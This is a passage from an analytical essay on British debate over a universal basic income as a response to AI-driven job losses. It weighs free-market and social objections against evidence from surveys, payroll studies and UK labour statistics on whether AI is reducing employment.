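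A better objection would be about how much extra tax people who are not famous or rich would have to pay. Davies noted in 2019 that free-market critics of UBI usually focused on practical matters such as cost, but Niemietz gives no estimate of the cost.

Niemietz's complaint about the rich also fails if Stockwood meant a payment only for displaced workers, since the Duke of Westminster would get nothing. The proposal would then resemble the targeted safety net that Niemietz wants, and the two men would disagree mainly about how generous it should be and what conditions to attach.

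### Keeping Universal Credit

Niemietz concludes that "UBI is a dead end." He would rather simplify the present welfare system and improve its work incentives, and he regards Universal Credit as a step in that direction that the government can build on.

He doesn't propose a specific change. One possibility would be to cut the withdrawal rate, the share of each extra pound earned that a claimant loses in reduced benefit. That would help a redundant bookkeeper who found part-time or lower-paid work, but not one who was ineligible under the means test.

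Davies had been much harder on Universal Credit. He wrote that its introduction had been rocky and that, by consensus, it had not resolved the problems of the older system and "may have made them worse". Those problems included intrusive questions, delays, complicated rules and effective tax rates of 80% or more on additional earnings, so that a claimant who earned another £100 might keep £20. Davies was writing in December 2019, while Universal Credit was still replacing the older benefits, and the changeover may have caused some of the trouble he saw. Still, the two papers give very different impressions of how promising Niemietz's alternative is.

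### Frost's complaint about the state

Below Niemietz's article, the same newsletter prints the opening of another by Frost, who was still director general, headlined *This infantilising Government is turning us all into wards of the state*. Frost complains that the state is growing and making people depend on it, but Niemietz does not make this argument. Daniel Hannan had recently taken over as director when the Hoover Institution (2026) interviewed him on 1 May.

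Frost writes that if Labour has any political philosophy, it is the belief that "the Government knows best" how people should spend their money and live their lives. In his view, this belief drives the growth of public spending and state power. His examples are plans to regroup police forces and to replace one two-tier system of local government with another, more remote one. He says power is moving from individuals to the collective and from local bodies to distant ones. Frost mentions neither Stockwood nor UBI in the printed opening.

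According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' summary of the podcast, Frost, Niemietz and the presenter, Reem Ibrahim, all concluded that UBI was "a political fantasy". They acknowledged a theoretical free-market case for replacing the current welfare system with it, but rejected it on the grounds that no government could reverse it, that it would fail people with particular needs, and that it would cut the link between work and market demand. The summary does not mention dependence on the state or the state's size.

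Frost's article could be applied to UBI, but it would help the critics less than they might expect. A UBI would give every resident state money and would need higher taxes, which Frost would presumably dislike. Yet it would also let people spend the money as they chose, without an official checking whether they had looked for work. Someone who objects to a government that thinks it knows best has at least as much reason to object to the conditions on Universal Credit as to a UBI.

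The claim that a UBI would be impossible to reverse is more useful. AI might disrupt the labour market for five years, but everybody in the country would lose money on the day the payment ended, including pensioners and people with secure jobs. Davies made a related point in 2019, warning that a generous UBI would squeeze out other public spending because politicians would find it impossible to reduce. Recent experience lends this some support, though "impossible" is a strong word for a political forecast. In 2024 the Labour government took the winter fuel payment away from most pensioners, and the following year it restored it to most of those who had lost it. A government that wanted only a soft landing for dying industries would take a considerable risk by introducing a payment to everyone.

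### Other writing from the institute

Davies's paper treats UBI as a serious idea with a long history. He traces it to the political writer Thomas Paine in 1797 and finds that interest in a guaranteed income has tended to return when technology is changing work quickly, people are anxious about earning a living, and the existing system of poor relief seems to be failing. This happened at the end of the eighteenth century, in the 1930s and in the 1980s, and he thought it was happening again in 2019. Stockwood's remarks fit the pattern, which may reassure people who expect the anxiety to pass but doesn't prove that it is groundless this time.

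Davies argues that the proposals of his day are either too small or too expensive. The pressure group Compass suggested paying working-age adults £60 a week and keeping means-tested benefits. Nobody could live on that, and it would have left in place the complicated rules and poor incentives that people wanted a UBI to remove. The Green Party suggested £89 a week, which would have replaced existing benefits at a cost of £76bn a year after savings. Davies thinks a payment that people could live on, even frugally, would be unsupportable.

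Davies concludes that a full UBI is probably feasible only after the economic transformation that its radical supporters expect. By that standard Stockwood spoke too early, because AI would first have to remove a great deal of paid work. But Davies also told sceptics that they needed reform ideas of their own, "however radical", and Niemietz's plan to build on Universal Credit is hardly radical.

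In June 2023, Ryan Bourne, a former head of public policy at the IEA, criticised a planned English trial of basic income in *£1,600 a month without lifting a finger?*, an article for The Times. The think tank Autonomy was raising money to pay £1,600 a month for two years to fifteen people in Jarrow, in the north-east, and fifteen in East Finchley, in north London, and to compare them with thirty volunteers who received nothing. Bourne argued that paying this much nationally would be prohibitively expensive, adding about £1 trillion a year to public spending, and that the trial would reveal little about how a national scheme would work.

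His criticisms of the design, which the Institute of Economic Affairs' *UBI* reproduces, are worth taking seriously. Someone who knows the payments will stop after two years, at a total of £38,400, might make a modest change of job or career, whereas a promise of payments for life would alter what they hoped to earn. The trial might therefore underestimate the shift in careers that Niemietz fears. Participants also would not pay the large tax rises that a national UBI would require, a point Bourne credits to Whyte, who said the trial offered people something for nothing. The trial would therefore probably make recipients look better off than they would be under a real scheme.

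On 9 June 2026, four months after Niemietz's article, the IEA's newsletter returned to guaranteed incomes with an argument for one kind. It was a preview of a book chapter by Chris O'Leary, who lectures in public policy at Manchester Metropolitan University. In *Can we get off the welfare state escalator?*, he says that the benefits bill has reached around £350bn and that welfare dependency is the biggest moral argument for reform. He blames the system rather than claimants, who he thinks are responding rationally to the incentives they face. He says the system raises taxes, crowds out voluntary mutual aid and keeps people out of work for so long that their health suffers.

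This is much nearer to a case against a society living on state payments than anything in Niemietz's article. Yet O'Leary wants the state to guarantee every citizen a basic level of income. He would do this through a negative income tax, an idea he takes from the economist Milton Friedman. People below an income threshold would receive money through the tax system, and the payment would fall as they earned more. The Duke of Westminster would get nothing, which Niemietz should welcome. But unlike Niemietz, O'Leary does not ask for conditions. He wants the scheme to be universal in design and simple to run, which are two reasons people give for wanting a UBI.

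## Commentators who objected to a society living on state payments

The Institute of Economic Affairs worried mainly about what a basic income would do to the economy, while other commentators worried about what it would be like to live on one. In February 2026 the Financial Times, which had interviewed Stockwood, published a column that named him, *UBI fans must remember a job is about more than the money*.

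### A job as an end in itself

To consider what jobs are for, the columnist imagines that AI destroys most or all of them. In one future, unemployment is permanently higher, people still in work pay more tax, and everyone else gets a UBI, though strictly the workers would get it too. The alternative is "extreme limits" on what anyone may use AI for. If those were the only options, the columnist would choose to have neither AI nor UBI, because the first future means "most of us being paid to sit around and do nothing".

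This objection rests on the belief that having a job is worth something apart from the pay. State payments could in theory replace wages, but not the routine, the people one meets or the meaning one finds in the work. For the same reason, the columnist supports several existing kinds of help, including grants for small businesses to install facilities for workers with mobility problems and subsidies for hiring people at the start of their careers.

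Such help can be worthwhile even if it loses money. Suppose a firm needs a £30,000 lift before it can employ a wheelchair user, and the state gets back only £20,000 in extra tax and lower benefits. The columnist would regard the £10,000 loss as a fair price for somebody having a job, and would accept some loss of innovation and productivity for the same reason. But a physically unsafe job is not better than none. In the columnist's view, the state should protect people's chance to have "a job of some kind" rather than shield "my job or your job" from new technology. A bookkeeper should be able to find somebody who will hire her, though she has no right to go on keeping books.

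That distinction is hard to maintain when a government limits AI, because it has to limit particular uses. If it banned AI from doing accounts, it would be saving bookkeepers' jobs, which the columnist says is not its business. It would also have to stop British plumbers from buying the same service abroad. A subsidy for every person an employer hires would fit the principle better, because it would support employment without favouring any occupation.

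The columnist accepts that tax credits might top up more people's pay and that young people might stay much longer in education. So the objection is to payments that replace a job, not to all state payments. Stockwood, who wanted displaced workers to retrain, could agree with nearly all of this.

The columnist also doubts that anyone will have to make the choice, because AI will probably be like the railways, which transformed society but benefited their users more than the companies that built them, some of which "lost their shirts". If that is right, Britain can have both AI and plenty of jobs, and Stockwood's windfall levy would have less to tax.

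### Who used the word "dystopian"

No established outlet appears to have called Stockwood's remarks dystopian. The word does not appear in the news reports by O'Donnell for GB News and Rogelberg for *Fortune*, or in HRreview's *Universal basic income discussed as AI raises job-loss fears*, a trade report that gives both sides. The HRreview report mentions that Keir Starmer, before he became prime minister, had said he was not drawn to UBI as a response to AI and preferred retraining.

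IBTimes UK came closer than the other outlets to reporting this objection. It said that, according to critics, "work provides structure, identity and purpose", but it did not name them. The long extract from the Guardian's report in Slashdot's *Universal Basic Income Could Be Used To Soften Hit From AI* is neutral. Beneath the extract, a Slashdot reader wrote that the promised utopia without work is "better described as 100 percent unemployment".

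Headlines in The Spectator and City AM used the word "apocalypse" in connection with AI. The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), a feature from the week after Stockwood's interview, begins with a former adviser calling AI "a bright spot" in the government's record. Later that year, City AM published Eve Nicholson's opinion article *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*. Its headline uses the word for the job losses, for which she thinks UBI is the wrong remedy.

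The word "dystopian" does appear in opinion pieces about UBI in general. In *A Universal Basic Income might not bring the utopia we imagine*, Big Issue founder John Bird worried that Britain was moving into "a postwar dystopian novel". He had *1984* in mind, and was writing during the Covid pandemic, years before Stockwood became a minister. Ava Liu, a research fellow at Harvard Law School, was not writing about Britain when she used "techno-dystopian" in *Beyond Redistribution* to describe the world that American technology leaders' proposals might produce.

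*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Mankind* (2026), an essay on the Libertarian Alliance website, mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an alternative to a future with a UBI. Its author sees nothing inherently absurd in the policy and does not name Stockwood.

These writers have different fears. Bird fears a state that controls the people it pays, while Liu fears that technology companies will keep their power and that the payments will be small. The libertarian essay raises the possibility that people without meaningful work would become "passive, hedonistic, and easier to control", a worry about both their character and their freedom. A response that addresses Bird's concern may not address Liu's, so it helps to consider loss of purpose, dependence on the state and dependence on companies separately.

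### Loss of purpose

Sarah Beth Spraggins (2026), in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) will make us miserable*, gives historical examples of the unhappiness that the FT columnist fears. She was writing in The Spectator in August in response to Elon Musk's promise of a "universal high income". She recalls the middle-class housewives whom Betty Friedan described in the 1950s and 1960s, many of whom were desperately unhappy despite having comfortable homes, modern appliances and a great deal of free time. She also mentions retired people who feel adrift, and research that links unemployment among men to suicide and substance abuse, though she admits that nobody can separate this link from the pressure on men to be breadwinners.

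Friedan's housewives are good evidence that comfort and leisure are not enough to make people happy, but they are a poor guide to life on a UBI. In the passage Spraggins quotes, they "wanted jobs and felt inadequately prepared". They relied on their husbands for money, whereas a UBI would have given them some of their own, which they could have spent on training.

People who have been shut out of work may be better placed to say what a job provides. A contributor to a University of Bath blog, who had worked with ex-offenders on back-to-work schemes, remembered them talking less about money than about belonging and "being treated like a human being again". The University of Oxford (2025) similarly reported that a job guarantee for long-term unemployed people improved their wellbeing by more than the pay alone could explain.

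Supporters reply that a UBI does not forbid anyone to work. A 2016 article in Prospect argued that it would give people more freedom to choose between work, leisure, education and caring, and would provide an income to people who spend much of their time caring for others. Bert Schouwenburg, in the Morning Star, questions the prestige of jobs, which he attributes to a "Puritan work ethic" that society has valued since enclosure drove people off the land and into industrial towns. He may be right about the origin of this attitude, but people who hold it will still be miserable without work.

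Permission to work is also of little use if AI has taken over bookkeeping and most other office work, because a bookkeeper with a UBI may then find that nobody is hiring. Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times writer whose argument the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) summarised, agrees that jobs matter beyond the income. But he thinks a UBI would help to create them, because recipients would spend it on services that somebody has to provide. He also thinks private employers would meet that demand better than a government that guaranteed everyone a job. Niemietz's account of new technology relies on much the same mechanism, except that customers have money to spend because prices fall. Both arguments fail if machines provide the services that customers spend this money on.

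But in that case AI would have taken away people's purpose, and refusing them a UBI would leave them without an income as well. The FT columnist is at least consistent in wanting both to reject the payment and to switch off the machine. Anyone who wants to keep the machine but reject the payment needs to say what the bookkeeper should live on.

Loss of purpose is a better argument against a UBI while jobs are still plentiful, because some people might quit jobs they would have been happier keeping. Spraggins thinks it is much harder for someone already in a rut of doing nothing to take up a hobby or a calling. If she is right, people could regret quitting and find the choice hard to reverse.

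Evidence about how many people would leave their jobs may not settle the matter. The MIT Press Reader's *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into* points out that any unconditional payment large enough to live on lets people refuse a job, and that some critics object to that. A 4% fall in working hours could mean that everyone on a 40-hour week goes home 96 minutes early on Friday, or that one worker in 25 stops working. Most people would care a good deal which it was, but it makes little difference to someone who thinks it wrong to pay even one able person who turns down work.

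When Switzerland voted in 2016 on a monthly income for every adult, a giant poster in Geneva asked, "What would you do if your income were taken care of?" Nicholson recalls that over three-quarters of voters rejected the proposal. They may have disliked paying people who don't work, or they may have been concerned only about the cost.

### Dependence on the state

Bird complains that anyone who receives a UBI becomes "an employee of the state", paid a wage by the government. He allows that his argument "may be riddled with holes", and the comparison with employment is one of them. Unlike an employee, someone living on a UBI has no duties, but also no work to withhold in a strike.

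In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), Joanna Bryson, who teaches the politics of AI at the Hertie School in Berlin, argues that it could be dangerous for people to have nothing to withhold from the state. Employment, she says, makes both sides more secure because each depends on the other. A hospital that stops paying its nurses soon has none, whereas a government that stopped paying a UBI would lose no services and save a great deal of money. She writes that if there is not enough money to keep everyone alive, "you can just cut off the spigot", and that people with no place in the economy become "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants".

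The University of Bath contributor argues that workers have won many of their rights through protest and strikes, and that by accepting a UBI they might give up "our only leverage". The libertarian essay warns of a "managerial caste" that pays people in return for "ideological obedience". Frost's phrase "wards of the state" expresses a similar dislike of dependence, though he was not writing about UBI.

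Supporters can answer that officials would have less power over a UBI than over present benefits. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) says that a UBI, unlike many existing safety nets, does not involve surveillance or work requirements. Today an official can stop one claimant's Universal Credit because she missed an appointment. Parliament would have to change the law to take away her UBI, and her neighbours would lose theirs too. As long as the payment stayed universal, the government could not punish a troublesome journalist by stopping hers.

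The Institute of Economic Affairs' podcast panel warned that no government could ever reverse a UBI. If so, no government could cut off the payments either, and Bryson's fear that one might do so would be unfounded. The panel's fear seems more plausible in a democracy, because almost every voter would be receiving the money. Bryson's is more plausible under a tyrant or if the money runs out.

However, the supporters compare a UBI with benefits, whereas Bryson compares it with wages. Somebody who moves from Universal Credit to a UBI becomes less dependent on officials, but a bookkeeper who moves from a salary to a UBI becomes more dependent on the state, even if no official interferes with her. The supporters' answer also works only if the payment is universal, because officials would regain their discretion if it went only to displaced workers.

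Even a universal payment needs a rule about who qualifies. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity warns that a residence rule could exclude more people than older schemes that require a record of past employment. Under a ten-year residence rule, for example, a nurse who had arrived nine years ago would pay tax towards the UBI but not receive it.

A government could also reduce the payment's value without announcing a cut. If it froze a UBI of £400 a month for ten years while prices rose by 3% a year, the payment would end up buying only what £298 bought at the start. The freeze would apply to everyone, but people with no other income would suffer most.

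Bryson would rather raise the minimum wage and enforce decent working conditions, so that people have the money to hire each other. She had recommended this to British parliamentarians some years earlier. It would preserve the mutual dependence she values, at least for people who keep their jobs. But it suits an economy with low pay better than one that is losing jobs, because a higher minimum wage also gives employers another reason to automate. The FT columnist warns that a badly chosen minimum can push the least able workers out of jobs.

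### Dependence on technology companies

Nicholson is more worried about the companies that might fund the payments. Her article does not name Stockwood and is mainly a reply to Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but her argument applies to the windfall levy Stockwood had suggested. She thinks a UBI would cost so much that funding it from ordinary taxes would mean taking back the money it gave people. That leaves a tax on the gains from AI, and she objects to "relying on tech CEOs for a replacement welfare state". She says citizens would become "passive beneficiaries of a system they no longer participate in", and the government would hand welfare over to "unelected corporations".

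Taken literally, this is wrong, because companies do not control how the government spends the tax they pay. Banks pay corporation tax but do not run the NHS. The Treasury would collect Stockwood's levy, and Parliament, not chief executives, would decide the size of the UBI.

But a company can have power over a government without running any of its services. For example, a UBI might cost £100bn a year, with £80bn of it coming from a levy on the profits of five companies. If a regulator then wanted to ban a dangerous product that earned half of those profits, the ban would cost the government £40bn a year, and ministers would have to cut everybody's payment or find the money elsewhere. They might well play down the danger to avoid losing the money.

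The companies could also avoid the levy, even though tax law gives the state a claim on their profits. Matthew Thompson, in a 2020 paper for the University of Liverpool, warned that a UBI might become a public subsidy for platform companies that exploit insecure workers while avoiding the taxes needed to pay for it. Marinescu similarly fears that the winners from AI will later refuse to share their gains.

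Liu objects that even if companies paid a levy in full, they would still control the technology. She argues that automation is partly a choice, though technology leaders present it as inevitable. Shops, for example, installed self-checkouts because executives wanted to cut labour costs by making customers do the work. If the state promises to look after displaced workers, companies can automate more aggressively, and everyone else can only ask for a share of the proceeds afterwards.

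Liu accepts that a UBI could reduce inequality and help people who lose their income, but she objects that it comes too late in the process. She wants workers to influence how companies use the technology, through unions, employee ownership and industry-wide bargaining. A UBI would not rule any of that out, and strikers who had one could hold out for longer. But employers have less reason to negotiate with a union if they can replace its members with software.

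Liu also doubts that redistribution alone would yield much. Altman once proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax land and the value of companies and share out the proceeds. She reports a projected payment of $13,500 a year after ten years, which she says is hardly enough to free people from needing to work.

Public ownership of part of the companies would also leave the problem unsolved. Under a scheme like the National AI Dividend Fund that Byrne proposed, the public would have a stake in the wealth without having to win an argument about tax every year. Yet if the dividends depended on AI profits, ministers would have the same reason to go easy on the companies. Funding a UBI from many different taxes would give any one industry less influence, but ordinary taxpayers would have to contribute more.

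Nicholson welcomes signs that technology leaders are losing interest in UBI. In April OpenAI published a paper with alternatives, including unemployment insurance, help to move into "human-centred work" and a public wealth fund. Altman, Microsoft, Anthropic and others have also funded RAISE US, an initiative on social growth in an AI economy. Its chief executive, Gina Raimondo, likened UBI to "the end of America". Technology companies and their leaders are an odd source for a welfare policy that does not rely on tech CEOs. A public wealth fund could also depend on the same companies' profits. And if a few AI companies came to earn a large share of the national income, the government would need their taxes for hospitals and pensions whether or not it paid a UBI.

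## Whether AI will reduce the number of jobs

The commentators' worries about purpose and dependence would matter most if millions of people could not find work. Niemietz doesn't expect AI to cause this, because he thinks the money that customers save will pay for new jobs. Liz Kendall also talked of new jobs, but Sadiq Khan warned of mass unemployment. For mass unemployment to last, AI would have to do much of the new work as well as the old, so that employers needed less human labour in total.

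A rise in unemployment next year would fit both forecasts, because a bookkeeper who loses a job needs time to find another, even when there are plenty. Niemietz expects other industries to take people on afterwards, returning the share of adults in work to roughly where it began, whereas under the other forecast spending grows without an increase in hiring.

AI could reduce pay as well as the number of jobs. Suppose employers want 30 million workers at today's wages, and AI cuts that to 25 million. If wages fell far enough, all 30 million might still find jobs, and the employment figures would not show that most people had become poorer. Britain's minimum wage would stop pay falling that far for many of them, so in Britain the number of jobs would probably fall first.

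### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). His description of AI as a "general labour substitute" challenges only one step in Niemietz's argument. Amodei can agree that bookkeeping will get cheaper and that plumbers will spend the money they save, but he doubts that this money will become someone's wages.

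In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a commentary on the essay, saanyaojha writes that AI is advancing on many kinds of work at once, and that most of the new jobs that would normally appear involve mental work to which AI is also well suited. AI is also moving up the scale of ability within each profession, so people of a certain general ability might lose out whatever their trade. Retraining, Stockwood's other remedy, would then be less useful, because a bookkeeper who qualified as a paralegal would be competing with much the same program.

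AI's effect on the number of jobs depends partly on the share of the work it can do. Suppose a program takes over part of a bookkeeper's work at almost no cost. She can then serve more clients, and all the bookkeepers keep their jobs only if demand for bookkeeping grows by the same proportion.

| Share of the work AI does | Clients per bookkeeper | Demand needed to keep every job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No growth |
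| 50% | 20 | 2 times as much |
| 90% | 100 | 10 times as much |
| 99% | 1,000 | 100 times as much |
| All of it | No bookkeeper needed | No amount is enough |

In May, Amodei himself mentioned two ideas that support the optimists, according to Fortune (2026). The first was the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that people may use more of something when it becomes more efficient. The second was Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% limits how fast the job gets done, and the person who does it becomes more valuable. Both ideas favour the bookkeeper in the middle of the table, but not in the bottom row, where AI does all of her work. Even before that point, demand might grow too slowly, because few towns need a hundred times as much bookkeeping.

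Even if AI could do every job, people might still find work as long as computing power was scarce. If an hour of computing earned £50 in drug research, nobody would use it to answer telephones for £10, so a person could do that job instead. But she could not charge much more than £10, and she would have to charge less as computing got cheaper. A true "general labour substitute" could therefore leave people in work but with wages too low to pay the rent.

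### Morgan Stanley's 8%

The figure quoted with Stockwood's remarks in January came from British companies, which told the bank Morgan Stanley that AI had led to a net job loss of 8% in twelve months, twice the international average, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). It is not a count of jobs lost across the country. An 8% loss across the whole economy would be about 2.4 million of the 30 million employees on British payrolls. Official figures from April, given in Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock as UK Job Losses*, show a fall of 74,000, or a quarter of 1%, over a year.

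Workplace Insight's *Artificial intelligence appears to cut more jobs than it creates* reported that Morgan Stanley surveyed nearly 1,000 companies in several countries, all of which had been using AI for at least a year. They were in five industries that the bank considered exposed to AI: consumer staples and retail, real estate, transport, health-care equipment, and cars. The survey left out firms that had no AI or had only just bought some, as well as schools, builders and restaurants. Insurance Journal doesn't print the question that the companies answered, but the job losses are those that managers attributed to AI, and a manager may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales were poor.

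British firms lost 23% of their jobs and made new hires equal to 15%, ITPro reports, while firms in Germany and Australia lost 24% but hired 20%. The losses include posts that employers left empty when somebody departed. British firms had a larger net loss because they hired less. American companies reported almost the same gain in productivity from AI as British ones, whose average was 11.5%, yet they created more jobs than they cut. This suggests that the technology alone did not decide the outcome.

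The survey also could not measure the effect that Niemietz relies on. If a supermarket uses AI to run its warehouses with fewer people and then lowers its prices, customers may spend the savings in a restaurant that hires a waiter. Morgan Stanley's total would include the jobs lost at the supermarket but not the waiter's new job. An 8% loss in the surveyed firms is therefore compatible with either no net loss or a large one across the country.

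A second Morgan Stanley survey covered banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services. British firms reported a net job loss of 6%, compared with an average loss of 5%, while German firms reported a gain of 1%. According to Pound Sterling Live, the bank described the results as "workforce reshaping" rather than mass unemployment. A separate global survey by S&P Global found that the share of companies reporting job losses from AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. Unlike Morgan Stanley's 5%, this figure counts companies rather than jobs, so a company that cut one job counts as much as one that cut a thousand.

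### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records are better evidence than managers' impressions. The most detailed study of them, the American paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

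Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each kind of job had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed kind would now have about 890, which is 19% less than the 1,100 in the other. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% doesn't mean that AI has destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs, though newspapers can easily report it that way.

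Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude there is no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. The 6% figure probably overstates growth in the wider economy somewhat, because the sample includes only firms that were present throughout, and surviving firms tend to grow faster than average. The sample also over-represents large employers.

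Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, while the rate at which young workers left those jobs fell. If AI is to blame, the typical victim is therefore a graduate who was never hired as a bookkeeper, rather than a bookkeeper who was made redundant. Stockwood spoke of "jobs that go immediately", but a payment for people who had lost their jobs would not reach that graduate.

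The study also allows a rough test of whether work moves from one occupation to another. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of these young workers at the start, so an 11% fall there reduced the age group's total employment by roughly 6%. Growth in the other occupations offset about 4 percentage points of that, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds down by about 2%. Niemietz predicts this kind of movement, but it was incomplete after three and a half years, during which employment grew in every older age group. The figures also do not show that the same people moved, and less exposed employers might have been expanding anyway.

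It is harder to say how much of the gap AI caused. A common alternative explanation is that the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 made employers more cautious. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the result barely changed. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025 and has kept widening since, long after rates peaked. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people mainly get AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown in those where people mainly use it as an assistant. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

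Differences in education are harder to rule out as an explanation. Without any adjustment, young people's employment did 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduces the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and home working as well reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so graduates may be struggling for some reason other than AI. But if AI is the reason, the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate. The data can't yet show which explanation is right. The two groups of occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT existed, especially during the pandemic, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

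According to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in America and Britain, beginning in 2022. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one payroll company's data. But ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so any decline before then needs another explanation.

### What the British figures show

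Britain's employment rate rose slightly, from 75.1% in July to September 2025 to 75.4% in the same months of 2026, according to the Learning and Work Institute's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026), an analysis of official statistics. Unemployment was 4.6%, down from 4.9% in the winter.

Other figures are worse. EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026) reported 690,000 vacancies in August to October, the fewest since 2014 outside the pandemic, and a provisional estimate that payrolls shrank by 34,000 in October. The number of employees on payrolls has generally been falling for two years, according to the Office for National Statistics (2026).

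Both sets of figures can be right. The employment rate comes from a household survey that includes self-employed people, whereas the payroll count leaves them out. A bookkeeper who loses her salaried job and becomes self-employed drops out of the payroll count but still counts as employed in the survey, even if she has only half the clients she wants. The ONS has also cautioned that changes to the survey make short-term movements less certain (EconoTimes, *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September*, 2026), so a rise of 0.3 percentage points is weak evidence for anything except that employment has not crashed.

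Between ChatGPT's release and January 2026, advertised openings in occupations likely to be affected by AI, such as software development and consultancy, fell by 37%, according to Bloomberg's analysis of official figures. Openings in other occupations fell by 26%. The exposed occupations therefore had 15% fewer openings than if they had declined at the same rate as the others. AI may explain some or all of that difference, but it is a poor explanation for the 26% fall in other occupations, which accounts for most of the overall decline.

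Employers have had other reasons to stop hiring. The government raised the minimum wage and employers' national insurance contributions, a tax on wages, and the economy was growing slowly. The ONS said that the recent fall in vacancies was concentrated in smaller businesses, where higher labour and operating costs were affecting hiring. Jobs in retail and hospitality, where many young people start work, fell by 140,000 in a year, according to Helen Gray, chief economist at the Learning and Work Institute. This is a problem for Niemietz, who gave eating out as an example of an industry that absorbs workers, but nobody has shown that AI caused the loss of restaurant jobs, and higher wage costs are a likelier cause.

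AI and taxes can also jointly cause a job loss. Suppose a receptionist costs a dentist £27,000 a year, and an AI booking service that could replace her costs £28,000. The dentist keeps her. A tax rise and a higher minimum wage then push her cost to £29,000, and he buys the service. She would have kept her job if either the tax rise had not happened or the AI service had not existed. Justin Moy, who runs a mortgage firm near London, told Bloomberg that a growing number of smaller businesses were turning to AI and outsourcing because staff had become expensive. When a job loss has joint causes, any exact division of the blame will be somewhat arbitrary, and so would a benefit that depended on it.

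### Darren Jones's warning

Darren Jones is one of the most senior Labour politicians to have discussed the subject since Stockwood did. International Business Times UK reported that when he warned about tax revenue and benefits in September, he also said AI could "crack" the economy and cause a populist backlash. He gave figures for the danger in a lecture on 30 November. A shortened version appeared as Jones (2026) in *A modern Britain*.

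Jones took his figures from the Windfall Trust, which estimates that AI could affect one to seven million British workers, depending on how fast employers adopt it. The state might lose up to £50bn in tax from workers and spend up to £20bn more on welfare, for a total cost of up to £70bn, which is more than the 2025/26 defence budget.

The range matters more than the upper limit because its two ends imply very different outcomes. One million workers would be about 3% of the number on payrolls, comparable to a bad recession, while seven million would be about 23%, enough to transform the country. The meaning of "affect" is also unclear. If the highest figures belong to the same scenario, each of the seven million would cost about £7,100 in lost tax but only £2,900 in extra benefits. Few people could live on £2,900 a year, so the estimate presumably includes many who find other work or don't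 qualify for benefits.

Jones agrees that the economy will create new jobs, "as it always does, but the transition matters", which puts him closer to Niemietz than to Amodei on whether AI will permanently reduce the number of jobs. His worry about tax doesn't depend on that question, because a government has to pay its bills during the transition too. It could also lose tax revenue without any fall in employment if profits that used to arise in Britain went to American technology companies.

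He also said that some businesses were thinking of laying off staff with 10 to 15 years' experience and replacing them with younger, cheaper people who were better at using AI. That may happen, but the evidence so far suggests that less experienced workers are faring worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers were falling behind while experienced ones were not. In Morgan Stanley's second survey, people with less than ten years' experience were the most likely to see their posts cut or left empty.

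### The AI Economics Institute

The government has responded to this uncertainty mainly by funding research. It set up the AI Economics Institute as a joint venture between the Treasury and Kendall's old department, chaired by Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the MIT Stone Center. In October the Treasury promised £10m a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Andrew Western, the employment minister, told a Labour MP on 30 November that the Budget had given the institute an additional £23m and that the government was monitoring AI's potential both to create jobs and to displace workers (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026).

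In its June prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) says that most estimates concern exposure, meaning the tasks that AI might be able to perform, and that much less is known about how firms have used it. Bookkeeping, for example, may be highly exposed even in a firm that still does it on paper. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that several of the best-known American studies do combine exposure with employment records. The institute wants to link official records with private data on how people use AI, which would help to show whether hiring falls at firms that have adopted it.

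It also says that existing economic models rely on untested assumptions about how easily AI replaces workers, how well those workers move to other jobs, and how much demand grows. Niemietz and Amodei disagree about these assumptions. A model will support Niemietz's view if it assumes easy movement and strong demand, or Amodei's if it assumes that AI is a near-perfect substitute for labour, but in both cases the result comes from the assumptions rather than from evidence. The institute does not set policy, so ministers would still have to decide whether anyone should receive a payment, even if its findings were clear.

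### Why history is a weak guide

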